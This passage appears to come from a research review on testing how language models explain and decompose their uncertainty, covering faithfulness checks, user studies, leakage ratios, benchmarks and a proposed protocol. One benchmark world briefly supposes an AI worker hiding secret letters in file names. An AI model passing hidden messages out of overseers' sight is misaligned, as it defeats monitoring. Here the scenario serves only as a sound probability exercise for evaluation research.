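To measure faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input. They recorded how much the entropy changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. Faithful explanations should mention the words that changed the entropy most, which would give a positive correlation. The baseline was a prompt with three examples that asked the model to point out the conflicting or supporting passages itself. They used 600 claims from each of two datasets, and the ranges below cover three models with 9 to 14 billion parameters:

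| Method | HealthVer (health claims) | DRUID (varied claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | −0.105 to −0.028 | −0.130 to −0.080 |
| CLUE, phrase pairs in the prompt | 0.005 to 0.007 | 0.014 to 0.089 |
| CLUE with steering | 0.020 to 0.033 | 0.098 to 0.102 |

The baseline explanations mentioned influential words less often than unimportant ones. CLUE reversed this for every model, but even a correlation of 0.102 accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The test also checks only whether a word appears, so an explanation could mention "5.0 million" and still be wrong about how it affected the verdict.

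Twelve people ranked explanations from the baseline and both versions of CLUE for 40 claims. A CLUE explanation came first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. These percentages, which Sun and colleagues present as a clear preference, appear to combine the two versions. Random rankings would have put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time, because two of the three explanations came from CLUE. Sun and colleagues also report that each version ranked above the baseline in the full rankings. Agreement between raters was moderate to low. People rated the steered version slightly lower for overall quality, even though it was more faithful by the automatic measure. People's preference for an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is true.

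CLUE also can't detect a knowledge gap. It always searches for agreements and conflicts, so if neither article gives the repair cost, it will still return the strongest phrase pairs it finds. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only uncertainty from conflicting evidence.

### Removing the named cause

A more direct test removes the cause that the model named and measures its confidence again. Suppose the prompt contains three articles about the bridge, and the model splits its answers evenly between 4.2 and 5.0 million euros. It blames a conflict between the first two articles. These invented results show its confidence in 4.2 million in two cases, one where those articles really give different figures and one where no article gives a cost:

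| Change to the prompt | The articles conflict | No article gives the cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Remove the second article | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Remove the third article | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Add the city's accounts | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Removing the second article supports the explanation in the first case and counts against it in the second. Removing the third is a control, because a shorter prompt might by itself change the confidence. Adding the accounts doesn't distinguish the cases, since a document with the right answer removes most kinds of doubt.

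The confidence should come from repeated samples or token probabilities. If the model states a new percentage instead, it may produce one that fits its earlier explanation.

The test can wrongly reject a true reason when the uncertainty has several causes. If the third article also said 5.0 million, removing the second might change little. The test is also harder to apply to a conflict in the training data, because nobody can delete one remembered article from the model. A researcher could tell the model which report to trust, but that might also give it the answer.

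Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, have built much of what this test needs. They ask a model whether a change to its prompt would change its answer, then make the change and sample new answers. They also ask the model which part of the prompt would affect the output most if removed. They compare the results with a fixed guess, because a model whose answers change only 5% of the time could score 95% by always predicting no change.

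Current models did better than the fixed guess overall but still made simple mistakes. In one example, a short misleading statement changed the answer to a school mathematics problem from 623 to 622 in nine of ten samples from GPT-5.5 and in all ten from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models had predicted it would make no difference. Training improved such predictions in three families of open models. However, experiments across models suggested that general knowledge of how language models behave might be enough to explain the gains, without special access to a model's own workings.

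These tasks mostly concern changes in the answer. To apply the same procedure to explanations of uncertainty, researchers would have to measure changes in confidence, and the model would have to name the cause before they removed it.

### What readers do with the reply

Readers interpret the same hedge differently, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents each phrase by the range of probabilities readers take it to mean. Two phrases might both average 75%, but if readers typically differ from that average by 4 points for one and 13 for the other, the first is the safer choice. The paper's system picks phrases that match the average and spread of a corrected confidence estimate, then rewrites the answer with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58%, but language models rated the phrases, so the ranges may not match those of human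 readers.

More detailed information about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from fixed AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and the others saw it for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for reasoning steps made people less confident in their own answers and less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

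The three displays also used different scores and designs. The word scores came from token probabilities and appeared as red highlighting, while the step scores came from the model's own estimates and appeared in a diagram, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of the display. It does show that users may treat an explanation of uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

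Showing the evidence may encourage checking better. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people assessing claims with an AI system rated explanations of its uncertainty as more helpful than no explanation, but they rated explanations of its verdict as about as helpful. They reported the evidence as useful more often than anything else on the screen. Some also noticed mistakes in the AI's reasoning when the explanation didn't match the evidence. If a model's explanation is that two articles disagree about the bridge repairs, and it links to both, the user can open them and see whether either gives a cost.

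## How can a decomposition be tested?

Suppose a system attributes 80% of its uncertainty about the Ostrel repair cost to input ambiguity and 20% to a knowledge gap. A researcher can check the cost in the city's accounts but can't look up the correct split, because nobody can observe a model's true uncertainty. Showing that the scores predict errors doesn't validate the split either, since a score labelled "knowledge gap" may be high whenever the answer is wrong, even if the cause was a vague question.

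### Is it all just clustering?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, extend this complaint to most of the field. Clustering sorts items into groups without labels to show whether the grouping is right. Semantic entropy clusters sampled answers directly, and scores based on the similarity between answers do so indirectly. Chen, Da and colleagues also include asking a model whether its own answer is true, because the answers it accepts form a separate group in its hidden states. All these methods measure consistency, and a model can be perfectly consistent while giving the same false cost in every sample.

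They also show that the methods differ in which questions they rate as uncertain. On a set of science questions, they took the 10% that each method rated most uncertain for Qwen 2.5 32B. The selections from semantic entropy and from the model's judgement of its own answers shared only about 15% of their questions, compared with the 10% that two random selections would share. The most similar pair of methods shared about 37%.

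The best reply is that an uncertainty measure should reflect how firmly a model "believes" its answer, even if the answer is wrong. If the model has firmly learned something false from its training data, a good measure should report high confidence, and the fault lies with the training. Chen, Da and colleagues answer that such a measure is useless as a safeguard, and that researchers already judge confidence scores by whether the answers are right.

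For a user deciding whether to trust "4.2 million", I think their answer wins.

The source of a model's uncertainty is a fact about the model and the question, such as whether the model learned the repair cost or whether the question has two readings. A researcher can control both of these without observing the model's "true" uncertainty. Tests that use such controlled changes supply the labels that clustering lacks.

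### Planting a known source

The most direct test is to create uncertainty with a known cause and check whether the method identifies that cause. Ambiguity is fairly easy to create by removing a detail from a clear question, as *Why Don't You Know?* does in its matched triplets. A knowledge gap is harder to create, because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

One solution is to train the model on invented facts, so that researchers know what it was taught. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes doing this with sentences such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali". A researcher could teach a model half of such facts and ask about all of them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses invented names, but warns that nobody can guarantee that they are absent from the original training data. Unfamiliar names can also reveal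 which facts the model wasn't taught. A model might detect that "Hoibalbali" is new to it, yet fail to detect that it has lost a fact about something familiar, such as the cost of a well-known bridge. Teaching it other facts about every invented name would remove that clue.

Another solution is to make a model forget. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) further trained models that answered easy science questions correctly to get those answers wrong. They then trained probes on the altered models and applied them to the original ones. On hard questions, these probes were better calibrated than probes trained without the forgetting, so an artificial gap in knowledge seems to resemble a real one inside the model. This method is especially useful for testing a decomposition because both versions of the model get exactly the same question, so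 the wording can't reveal which version lacks the fact.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify the source of their own uncertainty. It gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions, some of them unanswerable because of missing information or ambiguity. A model could answer, attribute its uncertainty to the question, or attribute it to its own limits. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often a label was right with the share of relevant cases the model found. The last row is calculated from the paper's formulas.

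| Model | Blames the question, knowledge tasks | Blames itself, knowledge tasks | Blames the question, reasoning tasks | Blames itself, reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
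| Always blaming the question | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |

Several models that seem good at spotting flawed questions are barely better than a program that labels every question flawed. The version of Qwen3 235B without extended reasoning scored 84.8 for recognising its own limits on reasoning tasks, while the reasoning version scored 0.0. Ren and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning teaches a model to assume that a solution exists, so when it fails to find one, it labels the question flawed.

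However, the low scores mix two failures. A model that confidently gives a wrong answer never names a source of uncertainty, but it is still scored as failing to recognise its limits. The unanswerable questions also came from different datasets than the answerable ones, so a model could get some labels right from the style of the questions alone. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

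### Changing one source at a time

If a method separates two sources of uncertainty, removing one source should lower only the matching part of the score. For example, clarifying an ambiguous question should lower only the part attributed to ambiguity, and supplying a missing fact should lower only the part attributed to lack of knowledge.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, prove that checking each part only against its own source is not enough. An undivided total falls when either source is removed. A method could therefore report the same total twice, once as "ambiguity" and once as "knowledge gap", and pass both checks. The test also has to confirm that each part stays still when the other source changes.

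In the invented example below, the user asks what the Ostrel repairs cost, and the model is unsure of the figures for both the pier and the whole bridge. Method A separates the sources of uncertainty, while Method B measures the total and splits it in half.

| Change to the prompt | A: ambiguity | A: knowledge | B: ambiguity | B: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
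| Specify the whole bridge | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Supply both costs | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Do both | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Add an unrelated passage | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Method A passes the test but Method B fails, even though Method B's ambiguity part falls after the clarification and its knowledge part falls after the model gets the facts.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) measures this failure with a leakage ratio, which divides the percentage change in the part that should stay fixed by that in the part that should change. A ratio of 0 means clean separation, 1 means complete mixing, and anything above 0.3 counts as substantial contamination. After the clarification, method A's ambiguity part falls by 97% and its knowledge part rises by about 2%, for a ratio of about 0.03. Both of method B's parts fall by 60%, so its ratio is 1. The 0.3 limit comes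 from work on image classifiers, and a different one may suit language models.

Existing methods often fail this kind of test. De Jong and colleagues trained classifiers on images, wine measurements and brain signals. Adding training data should have lowered the epistemic part and left the aleatoric part unchanged, but the aleatoric part usually rose. Shuffling the training labels should have raised only the aleatoric part, but under one common method both parts rose. The Bayesian decomposition did better, though no method separated the two perfectly. The same pattern may not hold for language models, where the interventions are different.

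They add that a high correlation between the two parts, like the one Mucsányi and colleagues found, doesn't by itself prove that the decomposition failed. Changing one source of uncertainty at a time avoids this problem.

With language models, the interventions themselves can go wrong. The prompt must supply both repair costs, because giving only the cost for the whole bridge would also hint at which repairs the user meant. A clarification can also add facts, which may be why clarifications lowered uncertainty even for the "knowledge gap" questions in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*. Or it can leave some of the ambiguity in place, as *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) acknowledges, and the remaining spread in the answers would then count as a knowledge gap.

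Supplying facts can legitimately raise the ambiguity part. If a model has only the cost for the whole bridge, it can give only that figure. Once it has both costs, its answer depends on which repairs the user meant. The test should therefore use questions where the model already gives a different answer for each reading.

Stated reasons can be tested the same way. For example, CLUE inserted a word and checked whether the explanation mentioned it.

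### Using questions with known probabilities

*ProbabilityBench*, published in October 2026, uses three simulated worlds to provide the exact probabilities that real questions lack. The worlds cover peer review, company defaults and secret messages between AI systems. In each world, a memo reveals only some of the facts behind a yes-or-no outcome.

The secret-message world shows how the exact probability arises. Half the time, an AI worker hides a secret letter at a fixed position in a file name, which otherwise contains random letters. The memo gives the file name and a range of $m$ letters that includes the secret one. If the letter at that position is in the range, a hidden letter would match it with probability $1/m$ and a random letter with probability $1/26$, so

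$$P(\text{hidden}) = \frac{1/m}{1/m + 1/26} = \frac{26}{26+m}$$

This is 0.96 when the memo names the exact letter, 0.87 when it gives a range of four letters, and 0.76 when it gives a range of eight. The model has to infer the position from examples.

If the true probabilities are known, a researcher can calculate the quantities that a decomposition is meant to estimate. For the company memo with a 0.123 chance of default, the entropy of the true outcome is 0.37. If a model estimates the chance at 0.30, the divergence of its estimate from the true probability is 0.09, and the two add up to 0.46. The entropy of the model's own estimate is 0.61, which differs from all three values. The researcher can then check directly whether an epistemic score is high on the memos where the divergence is high, as a good score should be.

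Dai and colleagues can also make the outcome harder to predict by leaving more facts out of the memo or, independently, by increasing a random adjustment that no memo reveals. Both changes make even a perfect reader less certain, but somebody could look up the missing facts. A method meant to tell whether looking something up could reduce the uncertainty should therefore respond differently to the two changes.

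So far, they have used the worlds to grade probabilities, not decompositions. They compared 16 models, giving each one 25 example memos and outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence in the peer-review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two. More information did not always help. GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence rose from 0.199 with no peer-review examples to 0.411 with 50. So if a researcher gives a model information and its knowledge score doesn't fall, the researcher should first check whether the model's real error fell.

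Dai and colleagues also found that a standard test for calibration within groups gave an error above zero even for the exact probabilities, because the samples were finite. Any new measure should first be tried on the true values to find the lowest error it can give.

In these worlds, outcomes are yes or no, fixed templates generate the memos, and no memo contains a false premise or an ambiguous question. A method could therefore pass this test and still confuse ambiguity with ignorance in an ordinary conversation.

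### Checking the location

The location of uncertainty in an answer is easier to test than its source, because people can mark each claim as right or wrong. Researchers then check whether the wrong claims have the highest uncertainty scores. They should compare claims within each answer, not across a whole dataset.

Simple rules are a hard baseline to beat. Numbers were wrong far more often than personal names in the biographies from *HalluEntity*, so a program that flags every number would already find many mistakes. A method that does no better than that program has learned which kinds of claim are risky, but not which claims the model being tested is unsure about.

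Labeling mistakes limit the score that even a perfect method can get. If 30% of claims are false and annotators mislabel a random 10% of all claims, a method that perfectly separated true claims from false ones would get an AUROC of only about 0.87. At least two people should therefore label each claim independently, and the researcher should report how often they agree.

The labels must also match what the method is supposed to find. *SpanUQ* (2026), which estimates uncertainty for short passages from hidden states, warns that consistency-based uncertainty is lowest on confident mistakes. Low uncertainty on those mistakes counts as a miss if the labels record truth, but not if they record how much the model's answers vary. Neither kind of label tests whether the method identified the source of the uncertainty, since a method can correctly flag the repair cost as uncertain and still attribute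 that uncertainty to the wrong cause.

### Does it beat a single score?

A correct decomposition may still not be worth having. Suppose half of a system's doubtful questions are ambiguous and half involve a knowledge gap. A search costs 1 unit, asking the user costs 2 and a wrong answer costs 10. Each remedy always fixes its own problem and never the other:

| What the system does | Average cost |
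|---|---|
| Always search | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| Always ask | 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 |
| Always do both | 3 |
| Choose by source, always correctly | 1.5 |
| Choose by source, correct 80% of the time | 1.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.5 |

A system with only a single score can do both whenever the score is low. A decomposition does better only if it identifies the right source more than 85% of the time. That threshold would be lower if asking were more burdensome or mistakes less harmful, but any fair comparison should include the option of doing both.

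**Predicting mistakes.** Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether information about ambiguity improves the prediction of errors. They trained one small network for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, and combined their predictions according to how ambiguous each question was. They tried this with the datasets' own ambiguity labels and with labels from a trained predictor. These are PRR values for Qwen3 14B:

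| Score | Dataset | No ambiguity information | Dataset's labels | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| Semantic Energy | AmbigQA | 0.392 | 0.460 | 0.520 |
| All six scores | AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Repeated prompting | TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| All six scores | TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

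Several individual scores gained more than 10 points. When the network already had all six scores, the largest gains were only 1.6 points with predicted labels on AmbigQA and 2.6 points on TriviaQA with a different design that penalised ambiguous questions.

The predicted labels often helped more than the datasets' own. For repeated prompting on TriviaQA, the dataset's labels made no useful difference, while the predicted ones raised the PRR by 36 points. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability of ambiguity carries more information than a yes-or-no label. But the predictor may also have picked up other signs of a likely mistake, in which case much of the gain has little to do with ambiguity. A network given the same inputs without any ambiguity labels would show which explanation is right. (TriviaQA's labels also came from a language model, so they may be less reliable.)

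The study also provides some evidence that hidden states contain information about ambiguity. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, classifiers trained on hidden states detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, while the uncertainty scores performed close to chance. On TriviaQA the hidden states had no advantage, and on AmbigQA the classifiers may have relied only on the questions' wording.

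**Deciding when to ask.** Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested a decomposition in agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. At each step, the agent rated its confidence in the next action and, separately, how incomplete the user's request was. If the second rating reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification. The tasks were set in a simulated household and a simulated online shop, and half of them had a detail missing. The two baselines each gave a single confidence score, and one of them could also see its earlier scores.

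The table averages the results for five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. The last row is calculated for an agent that always asks.

| Method | Household: F1 | Household: accuracy | Shop: F1 | Shop: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Single score with memory | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Separate request uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
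| Always asking | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

In the household setting, the decomposition raised F1 by 73% over the plain single score and by 36% over the version with memory. But an agent that always asks gets nearly the same F1, so the gain in accuracy, from 0.58 or 0.63 (depending on the baseline) to 0.68, is better evidence that the decomposition helped the agents tell complete requests from incomplete ones. In the shop setting, the agents did no better than chance at this.

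The prompts differed in more than the decomposition. All the prompts told the agents to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous, but only the new method's prompt defined a scale for missing details, told the agent to "be meticulous" and set a strict rule for asking. A single score with equally detailed instructions would have been a fairer baseline. The extra work may also have distracted the agents slightly, since average task completion across all the benchmarks fell from 28.6% with the plain single score to 27.0% with the new method.

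Matsnev warns that multiplying an agent's confidence at every step can appear to predict success only because failed attempts have more steps. In the standard household tasks, this product had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96 for GPT-5.1. Random numbers in place of the confidences did about as well, at 0.92 to 0.94.

One test of a decomposition is whether it helps people make better decisions. Villavicencio and colleagues compared detailed uncertainty displays with a single number. People who saw one score for the whole answer got 61.7% of the medical questions right, compared with 64.6% for those who saw scores for reasoning steps, 64.8% for those who saw highlighted words and 65.7% for those who saw no uncertainty information. None of these differences was statistically significant. Each group gave 384 answers, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more, so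 the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

The effect on checking was clearer. People who saw scores for reasoning steps opened the answer's links for 32% of questions, while those who saw no scores opened them for 56%. A partly highlighted answer carries a similar risk. *SpanUQ* warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the rest.

Other studies have had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which highlighting text by confidence helped people catch errors. In another, marking uncertain words made people rely less on wrong answers, but it often took them more time and didn't reliably improve their judgement of when to rely on the model. Explanations of answers made people trust right and wrong answers alike, while sources they could check helped them reject wrong ones. In a small preliminary study from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance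 on Large Language Models* (2025), asking the model follow-up questions did not make people more accurate.

None of these experiments compared telling people the source of the uncertainty with giving them a single number. The medical experiment could not have shown the main benefit of knowing the source, because participants could search or open a link but couldn't clarify an ambiguous question. A better experiment would let participants choose between searching, rewording the question and accepting the answer, with a penalty for each.

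### A protocol

A researcher with an open model could combine these tests as follows:

1. Invent 300 bridges, each with one repair cost for the pier and another for the whole bridge. Train the model on both costs for 100 bridges, one cost for another 100 and neither for the rest. Teach it other facts about all 300, so that an unfamiliar name is not a clue.
2. Ask about each bridge once with the repairs specified and once without. Add questions with several valid answers and questions about closures that never happened. Decide in advance which label is right when the question is vague and the model knows only one cost.
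3. Choose all thresholds on half of the bridges and test on the other half. Record the method's scores, then specify the repairs, supply both costs, do both, or add an unrelated passage of similar length. Sample new answers each time, at several temperatures.
4. Run the method on *ProbabilityBench* and compare its epistemic score with the model's exact divergence.
5. Have two people label every claim in a set of longer answers to real questions.
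6. Let the system answer, search, ask or refer the question to a person, with a fixed cost for each action and each mistake. Then repeat the comparison with human users.

Each stage needs a baseline and a condition for failure, which the researcher should publish before seeing any results:

| Stage | Baseline | The decomposition fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Planted sources | A classifier that sees only the question's text | It names the source no more accurately |
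| Interventions | The total score, reported under both names | The leakage ratio is above 0.3, or the unrelated passage has a similar effect |
| Known probabilities | The entropy of the model's own answers | Its epistemic score ranks the model's real errors no better |
| Location | Flagging every number | Its AUROC within answers is no higher |
| Use by a system | A single score, with the option of trying every remedy | The average cost is no lower |
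| Use by people | A single score with the same choice of actions | Their decisions are no better, or they miss more mistakes in unmarked text |

The text-only classifier is a fair baseline for detecting ambiguity, which is often visible in the wording. It should fail to detect the planted knowledge gaps, since the questions look the same whether or not the model learned the costs. If it does detect them, something in the questions reveals them, and the researcher has to rebuild the test before drawing any conclusion about the method.
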